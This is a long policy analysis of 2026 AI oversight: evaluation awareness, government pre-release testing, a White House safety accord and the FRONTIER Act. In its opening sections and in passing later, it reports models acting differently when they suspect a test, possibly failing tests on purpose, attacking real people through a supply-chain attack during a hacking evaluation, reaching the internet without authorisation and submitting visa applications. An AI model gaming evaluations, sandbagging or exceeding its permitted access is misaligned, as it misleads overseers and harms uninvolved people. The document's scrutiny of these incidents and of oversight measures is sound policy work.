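Whether a model suspects it is being tested matters most for alignment evaluations, which examine whether it does what its developers and users want, for example by giving it a chance to break a rule unnoticed. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. If a model behaves well because it suspects a test, that behavior is a poor guide to what it will do in ordinary use.

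The 96% figure does not show that Mythos 5.2 behaved differently, since a model can consider a possibility and then act as it would have anyway. Anthropic's own measurement addressed this more directly, using tools that read a model's internal activity and a second model that scored each test transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model had treated the situation as a test and that this had shaped a real choice. Mythos 5.2 scored that high in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

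In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the LessWrong blogger cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how the model's awareness of being tested changed its behavior. Even the direction of the effect is uncertain, since a model that suspects a test might be more careful, or more reckless because it assumes that nobody can get hurt.

During an AISI hacking evaluation in July, Mythos 5 recklessly tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. It used a supply-chain attack, in which the attacker tampers with software that the victims rely on. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly,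 it said that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies produced similar results. The researchers advise evaluators to count such behavior as evidence of a failure even when the model reasons that the situation is simulated.

This problem affects hacking tests less, because a model cannot fake an ability it lacks. It could still fail on purpose, which is another reason to be cautious about failed tests. A government can therefore establish fairly reliably that a model can break into a company's systems, but it has no comparably reliable way to tell whether the model will stay under control.

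### The case for testing by government agencies

Intelligence agencies usually know things that a developer cannot, such as which flaws foreign hackers are exploiting and what a hostile weapons program still lacks. In a classified evaluation, officials can test a model against this knowledge without revealing it to the company. Government testers also have no financial interest in an early launch. Auditors hired by the developer have a weaker claim to independence and may lack the necessary security clearances. Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, has insisted that any Senate deal give government experts a role in verifying and testing models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

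Zero Energy somewhat weakens the argument from secret knowledge. AISI built the range with a private firm and described it in public, and it still provided a clear warning. Secrecy probably matters more for biological weapons, because people could learn what to try from a published test.

Developers' most immediate objection is delay. The May draft of the order allowed the government 90 days with a model, and some in the industry pushed for 14 days, BGR reported. In July AISI estimated that two leading downloadable models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier. A 30-day wait would use up between a seventh and a quarter of the closed models' lead.

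The wait is at most 30 days, and AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in four. It also gives defenders time to find and fix flaws before attackers get the same tool. The order specifically mentions helping rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities.

Leaks are another worry, since a developer that gives the government an unreleased model is trusting it with one of the developer's most valuable secrets. The order calls for nondisclosure terms and for protection against hackers and disloyal insiders. AISI's experience in July shows that a government test can also expose outsiders to a model. AISI has since tightened the security of its testing, though it acknowledged in October that work remained.

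The charge of political favoritism is harder to answer. The NSA is part of the Pentagon, which was fighting Anthropic in court when Trump gave the NSA's director the power to decide which models count. That same month, Anthropic's models faced a ban after launch, while OpenAI received a request before launch. These events do not prove bias, since Anthropic had itself warned about Mythos and OpenAI faced restrictions two weeks later. But without published criteria, outsiders cannot tell whether officials are treating companies alike.

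The secrecy may also favor large companies over small ones. Stan (2026) points out in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the big developers have read the rules, while the White House largely left open-source developers out of the preview. A coalition of groups from the left and the right wants the framework published.

The last objection is to informal power itself. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reported that by mid-July the administration was deciding which companies could use new models from both OpenAI and Anthropic. Congress had passed no law on the subject. Kevin Frazier and Alan Rozenshtein titled their analysis of the order "AI Governance by Phone Call" (cited in Pompilio, 2026, *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*). A company that gives in to a request has no formal decision to appeal, and the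 order creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court.

Defenders of the process can reply that it was available within weeks, while a law might have taken years, and that a developer remains free to refuse. The argument about speed is strong, since Mythos had already shown what such models could do. But after what happened to Anthropic in June, it is hard to accept that developers are free to refuse.

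Critics disagree about the remedy. OpenAI objected to government control over access, while Senate negotiators considered a formal power to block unsafe models, with companies able to challenge a block in federal court. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues for verifiable evidence instead of "institutional faith".

If testing begins only when a company plans a release, none of these remedies would have covered the prototype behind the Hugging Face break-in.

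## The White House accord and the Super Intelligence Force

Six companies signed the accord with President Trump on September 29, 2026. It applies from training onward, so it can also cover models that a company uses only internally. The companies promised to monitor their models, have outsiders check the monitoring and report the results to their boards, but the accord contains no penalties. On December 3, the Super Intelligence Force, the White House task force, agreed with the companies on the first deadlines.

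### What the six companies signed

Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, signed for the company, whose chief executive was giving a keynote speech that day. Trump published the document as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using his preferred term for artificial intelligence, while Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, calls it the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities.

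The text fills about a page. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it calls on companies that train and deploy frontier models to set up four layers of control:

1. **Internal controls.** The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and after release. The controls cover hacking, biological and chemical threats, and they should keep models from getting into other systems in unintended ways.
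2. **An internal checking team.** Its staff confirm that the controls work and that the company fixes the problems they find.
3. **An outside auditor or evaluator.** It makes its own assessment of whether the controls work.
4. **A board committee.** Independent directors receive reports from the staff and both sets of auditors, and make sure the company fixes what they found.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. The accord adds that it may eventually make sense to turn these measures into laws or regulations.

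Public companies already handle their accounts in much this way. Managers run the financial controls, internal auditors check them, an outside firm audits the accounts, and a committee of independent directors hears from all of them. Congress strengthened this arrangement with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. The act made executives personally certify their companies' accounts, restricted the consulting work auditors could sell to the companies they audit, and created a body to inspect auditors. The accord has no such legal support.

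Zuckerberg was the accord's main author. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traces the idea to a state dinner for Chinese President Xi Jinping the week before. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reports that he sat next to House Speaker Mike Johnson at the dinner. Zuckerberg then discussed principles with Huang and sent a draft to the other executives before their lunch at the White House. Huang and administration officials helped shape the text.

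Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the lunch, but neither company signed the accord, and it is unclear why. Microsoft is unlikely to object to voluntary pledges in general, since it has signed the Dumfries House Principles, ten commitments that grew out of a meeting with King Charles III, as LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*. Both companies train large models, so their absence from the accord is a significant gap.

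### What "morally binding" means

Trump told reporters that the accord was "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. Unlike a constitution, which courts enforce, the accord imposes no fine or loss of license on a company that ignores it. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, writes that the accord makes industry self-regulation Washington's formal response to the summer's safety failures.

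A developer that breaks its promise could still lose the confidence of customers and investors, or be punished by the administration, which has shown that it can hurt a developer without any law written for AI. Anthropic lost its federal business in February and had to take two models offline in June. But neither penalty was related to a broken safety pledge, so a chief executive could reasonably conclude that good relations with the White House matter more than a thorough audit.

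Breaking a public commitment also carries some legal risk. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive business practices, and it has brought many cases against companies that broke their published privacy promises. A developer that advertised an outside audit and never had one might face a similar case. The FTC would have to show that the claim was likely to mislead customers about something that mattered to them. That is easier with a specific promise, such as hiring an auditor by a certain date, than with a general promise to monitor models.

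Trump did not seem to have this route in mind. When he listed the agencies that would deal with harmful uses of AI, he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA but, as Duball noted, not the FTC.

### The task force and its demand for incident reports

Five days after the lunch, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, according to Ruberry (2026) in *Trump unveils AI task force*. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is a vice chair under the intelligence director, Jay Clayton. The other vice chairs include Scott Kupor, a former partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who wrote the memo calling Anthropic a security risk.

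The task force adopted its charter at its first official meeting, on October 15. That started a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle the technology, as Stan (2026) explains in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. Counted from the meeting, the period ends on February 12, 2027. Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, run a working group on the accord.

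The task force also asked the president's science advisers for a report on AI risk. The report will cover threats to computer networks and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and other research that people could misuse, and "model control and accountability". Participants did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting, according to a White House account.

By then, a model that Anthropic was testing had submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reported that this had already led to the task force's first "action". That week its leaders warned every AI company that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility".

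This demand goes beyond the accord, whose four commitments don't require companies to tell the government when something goes wrong. Michael's job is to build a reporting system that gives officials early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards. Early warning could have helped in the summer, because an official who heard in May that OpenAI's agents were reaching the internet could have asked why the tests were still running.

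It is less certain that companies will report candidly. Michael fought Anthropic for much of the year, and the company is now supposed to send him accounts of its failures. A developer that expects officials to use a report against it has a reason to report late or describe the incident as narrowly as it can.

Aviation regulators dealt with this problem long ago by letting pilots report their own mistakes to a system run by NASA, not by the agency that punishes violations. Pilots who report promptly get some protection from penalties. The task force has threatened companies that report late, but it might get earlier reports if it also protected companies that report on time.

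### The schedule agreed on December 3

On December 3 the task force's leaders met the six companies, with SpaceX, another of Musk's companies, now listed in place of xAI. The White House published the resulting commitments that evening. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what each company agreed to do:

| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
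| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

These dates make the accord easier to check, because a company will either have hired an auditor by New Year's Day or not. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), quoting the news site Semafor, still describes the accord as "nonbinding", and a company that misses a date faces no set penalty.

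The schedule also sets no deadlines for the most important work, the audit and the technical controls. Each company will write its own timeline for the controls, so one could plan to have them running in March and another in 2028. The board meeting is only a goal. If a company hires its auditor at the end of December and its board committee meets a month later, the directors will probably have to rely on what the company's own staff tell them.

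Under the accord, the auditor's findings go to that committee, and none of the four commitments requires the company to publish them. The task force's 120 days run out less than two weeks after the last deadline. Clayton and his colleagues should know by then which companies hired auditors, but they may have few or no findings to guide their recommendations.

### How much an outside review can establish

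Anthropic, one of the signatories, had published a report claiming that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of causing catastrophic harm through misalignment, meaning that a model acts on aims its developer did not intend. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had already reviewed that claim in October 2026.

METR's best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic had said, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and to the training meant to make the models behave well. METR judged that the report fell well short of ruling out misalignment, and it doubted that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

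METR had also seen examples that Anthropic left out of the public version of the report, and these led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

That finding is the best argument for the accord's outside auditors. They are supposed to assess whether a company's controls work, and METR learned something about this because it had access to nonpublic material. Auditors could go further and try out the controls themselves, for example by staging a false alarm to see whether the staff on call stop the test. Such an exercise might have exposed the weakness at OpenAI before the real alarm in June.

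METR could not settle the much harder question of whether the model itself is safe. Models may recognize a test, and reviewers may not know what a well-hidden problem would look like. METR's reassurance also holds only for a short time, because it depended mainly on the limits of the models Anthropic had in July, and Anthropic released more capable ones in November. A company that audits once a year would often be relying on a judgment about models it had already replaced.

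The accord does not distinguish between these two questions, so if an auditor reports that all the controls ran as designed, the company could present this as proof that its model is safe. METR avoided this problem by publishing both its agreement with Anthropic's conclusion and its low opinion of the evidence, but the accord does not require auditors to publish anything.

### Voluntary or binding rules

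One argument for voluntary commitments is that companies can agree to them quickly. Zuckerberg and Johnson talked at the state dinner, and about a week later six companies had signed. Congress has taken far longer without agreeing on a law. Johnson told reporters that advances in the technology had "rendered obsolete" an earlier House report on AI policy, and that consensus remained "elusive".

The same pace of change also supports flexibility. A statute that required a particular test could force companies to keep running it after models had learned to recognize it, while the signatories can change their standards at their next meeting. Companies also know their own systems better than anyone in government. Trump made a similar argument when he said it was "very hard" for outsiders to get into such complex models. But the accord he signed depends on outsiders doing that, which weakens his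 point, and government evaluators in Britain and the United States already test frontier models.

A joint pledge may also ease competitive pressure. If only one company spends months on an audit, it may lose customers to a faster competitor, but that risk is smaller if all of them do it. Zuckerberg called the accord a start that "the whole industry could come to", and Huang said that developers were "moving together as one". This benefit depends on every major developer taking part and keeping its word, and Microsoft and Amazon have not joined.

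Critics object that the companies keep control of the audit. Each signatory hires its own auditor and can presumably replace it. Only a few organizations have the skills to audit a frontier model, and with only six potential clients under the accord, losing one would hurt an auditor's business. Public companies also choose and pay their financial auditors, but a regulator inspects those auditors and can bar them from auditing.

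The companies can also withdraw from the accord. They are most likely to do so when an auditor finds a serious problem just before a launch and a competitor is about to release its own model.

Basu notes that on the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI's leaders had disregarded staff who raised safety concerns well before the summer's break-ins. The accord's internal teams will do little good if executives can ignore them in the same way. The accord tries to prevent this with a board committee that would hear from those teams directly, but the committee can work only if the directors are willing to overrule management.

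The best-known statement of the case for binding rules came 13 days before the accord, in a letter to the leaders of the Senate that ARI (2026), short for Americans for Responsible Innovation, signed with 19 other organizations and five individuals. The coalition is politically broad. It includes the progressive group Public Citizen and the conservative Institute for Family Studies, as well as Consumer Reports and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. They asked the Senate for three things:

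- The government, rather than the companies, should set safety standards that it can enforce.
- Audits of AI models should be both mandatory and independent.
- Federal law should set a minimum that states can exceed.

The letter called recent voluntary promises of transparency "a step forward", but argued that the companies decide how far they go. It cited the summer's incidents and whistleblowers' accounts as evidence. This evidence supports the claim that companies have failed to police themselves, but it does not show that government standards would have prevented the failures. The White House's testers were reviewing OpenAI's GPT-5.6 in June, when the problems inside OpenAI were already growing.

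Duball reports that Alex Pascal, the executive director of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, wants legal liability as well as regulation. Pascal argues that developers race because the public bears much of the harm when something goes wrong. If companies had to pay for the damage, they would have a reason to slow down even without inspections. A class action against OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in may test how far existing law imposes such liability. The accord does not address the race directly, since none of its four commitments limits how fast a company may build a more capable model.

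The signatories and their allies disagree about what the accord achieved. Amodei, the industry's most prominent advocate of slowing down, called it only "a start". David Sacks, Trump's adviser, treated it as a success in itself and wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility".

The argument for flexibility is strongest for technical standards. METR's review suggests that even specialists do not yet know how to rule out misalignment, so nobody could comply with a law that required proof of safety. The argument is much weaker for the audit's independence, because Congress could decide who approves the auditor, what the auditor may see and who receives the findings, and those rules would not go out of date when the next model is released.

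## The FRONTIER Act: disclosure, audits and state law

No law requires the outside audits in the White House accord. The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced on July 23, 2026, would require large developers to undergo such audits, publish safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours. It would also let the Commerce Department suspend a dangerous model. Much of the dispute over the bill is about state law. The July version would override parts of laws in California, New York and Illinois, while a revision that Trahan outlined on November 19 would set a minimum standard that states could exceed.

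### From the June draft to the July bill

The bill began as part of a much larger proposal. On June 4, two days after Trump signed his order on testing, Obernolte and Trahan released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. Two more members from each party joined them on the 269-page draft, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft also dealt with worker training, fraud and the energy use of data centers, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

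Trahan's office described the draft as a way to turn the leading state rules into "nationwide standards" (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Frequently Asked Questions*, 2026). In exchange, states would have lost the power to regulate AI development for three years. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework anyone had proposed, but thought its preemption clause would make it do more harm than good.

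Seven weeks later the sponsors introduced the part on frontier models as a separate bill and dropped most of the rest. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* (2026), a commentary from the Canary Institute, describes the main changes:

| | June draft | July bill |
|---|---|---|
| Developer tiers | Two, based on revenue | Three, based on computing power, revenue and spending |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours |
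| Emergency orders | No | Yes |
| Whistleblower protections | Yes | No |
| State laws it would block | Most rules on AI development, for three years | Rules on transparency, audits and incident reports, with no end date |

OpenAI admitted its role in the Hugging Face break-in two days before the sponsors introduced the bill. Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, said such an incident "shouldn't stay behind closed doors" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). Another sponsor, the Virginia Democrat Suhas Subramanyam, wanted to add rules on containing models during tests and hoped for a committee vote in September (Kelley, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, 2026). LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the bill as pending in House Energy and Commerce, so its sponsors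 will probably have to reintroduce it in January.

### Which companies the bill would cover

The July text of the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) sorts developers into three tiers. A company in a higher tier also has all the duties of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Threshold | Duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a transparency report with each new model; report critical safety incidents |
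| Large frontier developer | Over the past 36 months, more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an auditor every year; register with the Commerce Department; report on risks from internal use, normally every three months |
| Very large frontier developer | Over the past 36 months, more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Hire a government-licensed organization to assess its safety continuously |

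The revenue and spending totals include companies under common control, so a developer cannot stay below a threshold by splitting itself up. All revenue counts, including revenue unrelated to AI. The Canary Institute estimates that about five companies would be in the top tier.

Suppose a company called Larkspur has just finished its first large model. Its classification goes like this:

1. The initial training took 7 × 10²⁵ operations, which is below the threshold. Larkspur then used another 4 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and earns rewards for doing well. The bill counts both, for a total of 1.1 × 10²⁶, so Larkspur is a frontier developer.
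2. Larkspur's revenue over the past three years was $20 million, $130 million and $450 million. The total of $600 million is above the $50 million threshold but below $5 billion.
3. It spent $400 million, $900 million and $2.7 billion on AI development in those years. The total of $4 billion is above the $1 billion threshold but below $10 billion.
4. Larkspur has passed both tests for a large frontier developer and neither test for a very large one, so it belongs in the middle tier.

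Once the law had been in force for a year, a company in Larkspur's position would have 90 days to publish a framework and hire an auditor.

A company must meet both the spending and revenue thresholds to move up a tier. If Larkspur spent $12 billion over the next three years but earned only $4 billion, it would stay in the middle tier. The bill only partly closes a loophole for well-funded laboratories that have no revenue, although the Canary Institute credits it with closing the loophole and gives the example of Safe Superintelligence, a $32 billion company. A laboratory with less than $50 million in revenue stays in the bottom tier however much it spends, so it needs no safety framework or auditor. It must produce a transparency report only if it offers its model to outsiders. Otherwise, its main duty is to report incidents.

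The Commerce Department also cannot lower the computing threshold, only raise it, even as smaller models become more capable. The Canary Institute wants Congress to reverse this.

### Safety frameworks and audits

A safety framework is a developer's written plan for managing catastrophic risk. The bill defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do at least one of these things in the incident:

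- give help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon that is not publicly available
- carry out a cyberattack, or commit what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

The framework has to explain how the developer decides that a model is dangerous, protects it from theft, and decides whether to release it or use it internally. The provision on internal use would have covered the prototype behind the Hugging Face break-in. The Commerce Department would set minimum requirements, but each developer would choose its own risk thresholds.

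An auditor would check each year whether the company had followed its framework. The auditor and the company could not have a financial stake in each other, and the auditor's fee could not depend on the result. The auditor would have access to all the records, staff and systems it reasonably needed. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company would have to publish a summary and a redacted copy, which the White House accord does not require.

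A company could pass this audit with a weak framework, because the auditor checks only whether the company did what it promised. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, points out that only the top tier gets a tougher review. In that tier, a licensed verifier judges whether the developer's safeguards are adequate and reports at least every six months.

Under the bill, adequacy depends on whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Nobody has a reliable way to measure either one. Two honest verifiers could disagree about how likely a model is to help someone start a pandemic, and about how much its medical research is worth. METR's review of Anthropic's risk report shows how hard it is to assess even the risk. The bill leaves the choice of methods to the verifiers, who propose them when they apply for a license, and to the officials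 who approve them.

The procedure is better designed. The verifier sends its report to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time, so the developer cannot soften it first. The developer has 14 days to say what it will fix, and the verifier then has seven days to say whether that is enough. The bill doesn't require the developer to make the fixes, though Commerce could do so by regulation.

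Developers would still choose and pay their verifiers, as under the accord. But a verifier would also have to satisfy the government, because it could lose its license if a model it had approved turned out to be unsafe. It could keep the license by showing that it had reported the problem and the developer had failed to act.

Commerce would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, developers would have a year from the first license to hire a verifier, and the first report could come six months later. If everyone used the full time allowed, the first report would come at least two years after the bill became law. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would run the system. The Canary Institute notes that the bill gives this official no budget or fixed term and does not require Senate confirmation.

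### Incident reports

A developer would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident once it had good reason to believe that one had happened. Four kinds of event count:

- Someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, or changes or steals them.
- A catastrophic risk causes actual harm.
- The developer loses control of a model.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

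The bill does not define "loss of control." The Canary Institute interprets it to include any escape from a test environment, and wants Congress to put that in the bill. On that interpretation, OpenAI would have had to report by early June that its agents had accessed the internet without authorization, about six weeks before Hugging Face disclosed the break-in. On a narrower interpretation, OpenAI could have argued that it still controlled the agents because it could shut them down. The law should define the term, because the interpretation could determine whether a developer must report such an incident.

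A report must give only the date, the reason the event qualifies, and whether it involved internal use, though Commerce may ask for more by regulation. The Canary Institute objects that the bill gives officials no power to demand documents or testimony, a power the National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates plane crashes. It also points to the Cyber Safety Review Board, which the government created in 2022 without subpoena power and dissolved in January 2025 in the middle of an investigation.

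This criticism is fair for the lower two tiers. But for the top tier, the bill lets the Under Secretary order a special assessment after an incident, and the verifier carrying it out has a legal right of access to the company's records, staff and systems.

### Emergency orders and penalties

The July bill would let the Secretary of Commerce restrict or suspend the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. This differs from licensing because a developer needs no approval until the government steps in. The power covers all three tiers and works in stages:

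1. The Secretary issues a provisional order, after giving the developer a chance to respond and fix the problem unless the danger is too urgent. The order lasts up to 45 days.
2. The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing. The Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request and has to show that adequate evidence supports the order.
3. The Secretary may then issue a final order for 90 days, and may renew it only on a new finding that the danger still exists.
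4. The developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington.

Except on constitutional grounds, a court could not review the provisional order until the government issued the final one, so a company might have to shut down a model for six weeks before it could go to court. That would be a heavy burden if the government were wrong, but waiting for a court case of ordinary length would defeat the purpose of an emergency power.

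The opposite problem is that the Secretary might not learn of a risk in time. A licensed verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours, but only the top tier has licensed verifiers. The Secretary can also ignore the referral.

The bill would make this the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That would limit the informal pressure the White House used in the summer, though perhaps not by much. The clause applies only when imminent catastrophic risk is a substantial part of the government's reason, so officials could avoid it by giving another reason, such as keeping a model away from foreign nationals.

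Breaking an emergency order would carry a penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day, and a person who broke one willfully could go to prison for up to ten years. Most other violations, including failures to publish, audit or report, would carry penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. State attorneys general could also sue for these smaller penalties, unless the US attorney general had already sued over the same violation.

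### Recursive self-improvement in the November revision

On November 19 Trahan released a section-by-section summary of an updated bill, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service. The update adds recursive self-improvement as a risk category.

A gap in the July bill could let a company hand over most of its research to AI systems without having to address the change in its framework. A model that designs its own successor harms nobody by doing so, and the work may be legal and exactly what the developer wants. The bill's definition would cover this work only if it created a foreseeable risk of mass casualties or enormous damage through one of the three kinds of conduct.

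The risk of recursive self-improvement is easier to name in law than to measure. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of an OpenAI policy proposal, warned in June that metrics for it did not yet exist. A regulator might begin by measuring how much of a company's research runs without human review and how much faster each new model arrives. Companies hold nearly all of this evidence, so a reporting duty is useful even before anyone agrees on what level is dangerous. The Act's final wording will determine whether developers only have to report on self-improvement or whether self-improvement can also trigger an emergency order.

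### The three state laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow safety frameworks, gives them 15 days to report incidents, and protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, also requires frameworks, but incident reports are due within 72 hours and fines reach $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315, which takes effect at the same time, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups the three laws together by their focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

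The heavy overlap between those subjects and the FRONTIER Act is intentional. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that the June draft would not override the three laws, while DLA Piper thought it could. The July bill bars states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning outside audits, incident reports or transparency about catastrophic risk. The sponsors' own summary names all three laws as targets, although the word "new" might seem to spare existing laws (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026)).

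The July bill would still let states regulate how businesses use AI, protect children, apply general laws on privacy and consumer protection, and set terms for their own purchases. California's whistleblower protections would probably survive because they fall outside the three subjects. The emergency shutdown power and the cap on self-improvement that California's November report recommended might also survive, although a developer could argue in court that they conflict with the federal law.

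A more serious weakness is that the state rules would end before the federal ones were in place. If the president signed a bill with the July wording on March 1, 2027, the state rules would lose their force that day. The federal system for receiving incident reports might not open until August 28, and developers would have until March 1, 2028, to publish their frameworks. Some supporters objected to this gap. Capitol Releases quotes a supporter's request that Congress keep state laws in place until "their federal replacements are ready".

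The gap could also become permanent. The Canary Institute points out that nothing in the July bill makes preemption of state rules depend on the new federal duties. If a court struck down the disclosure rules, preemption might remain, leaving developers subject to neither set of rules.

Trahan's November revision largely solves both problems by making the federal rules a minimum. California could keep enforcing its law while Commerce wrote its regulations, and New York could later require reports within 24 hours if 72 proved too slow. Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies had asked the Senate for such a minimum in September.

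This approach would sacrifice uniformity, which was one of the bill's main attractions for its sponsors. In July, Trahan promised developers "a single, clear national standard", and her Democratic cosponsor Scott Peters warned of a "fifty-state patchwork". A company would have to follow the strictest rule on each subject and might have to file similar reports in several places. Congress could reduce the paperwork by letting one report satisfy every government that accepts its contents, while still letting states ask for more.

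### Supporters and opponents

OpenAI supports parts of the bill. Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, backed the audit requirement at a meeting with lawmakers in September, the first time the company had supported a federal mandate for outside assessment, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. In June, OpenAI had proposed writing the main state rules into federal law and then preempting the states, and the July bill came close to that. Lehane spoke two months before Trahan's revision, so his endorsement is weak evidence of whether OpenAI would accept a minimum that states can exceed.

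Critics of preemption come from both left and right. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the power of big technology companies, said the June draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling". She also feared for state laws on child safety and civil rights. The July version addressed much of this criticism by narrowing preemption to catastrophic risk, and it won over the consumer group Public Knowledge, according to Rep. Lori Trahan's office.

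Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* still objected to preemption and to the lack of a way for whistleblowers to report violations. The second objection is partly wrong, since the July bill would let any member of the public confidentially report a critical safety incident. But it would not stop a company from firing an employee for making such a report. The June draft had protections that the sponsors could restore.

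Republicans are divided too. The White House wants to limit state regulation and has intervened against fellow Republicans. It sent a letter calling a frontier AI bill by Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, "unfixable", and the bill died in the state Senate. Fiefia has since defeated a sitting state senator and will join the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

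Changing the preemption clause to a minimum standard should appeal to the many House Democrats who objected to the July clause, but it risks losing other votes. Stan reported that a Senate draft in September would also have overridden state AI laws, which suggests that negotiators there considered preemption necessary for a deal. A minimum standard also makes Trump's signature less likely, given his opposition to state AI laws.

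### Would the bill protect large companies from rivals?

Large companies can benefit from regulation when smaller rivals struggle to afford to comply. In October 2025, David Sacks, Trump's adviser, accused Anthropic of pursuing a "regulatory capture strategy" by stoking fear to get rules that would hurt start-ups. Representative Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican who cosponsored the FRONTIER Act, says the bill avoids this problem by covering only "the handful of companies developing the most powerful frontier AI models".

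The thresholds mostly support Franklin's argument. A start-up that trains smaller models has no duties under the bill. A start-up that trains a frontier model but has little revenue must write a transparency report and disclose incidents, which costs little compared with training the model. The most expensive duty, continuous assessment by a licensed verifier, applies only to the largest companies.

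The middle tier might hurt a smaller rival. Suppose the audit, legal work and fees cost $10 million a year. A company that had just reached this tier would pay $30 million over three years, which is 3% of its $1 billion in development spending but 60% of its $50 million in revenue. Its investors could probably afford this, because they would already be funding development that cost 20 times the company's revenue.

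The fines are harder on small companies, since the maximum is the same for all. At $1 million a day, a single violation lasting 17 days could cost a company with average annual revenue of about $17 million a full year's revenue. A company that had just reached the top tier would take more than four years to lose the same share of its revenue. A judge could impose less than the maximum, but the bill doesn't tie fines to company size.

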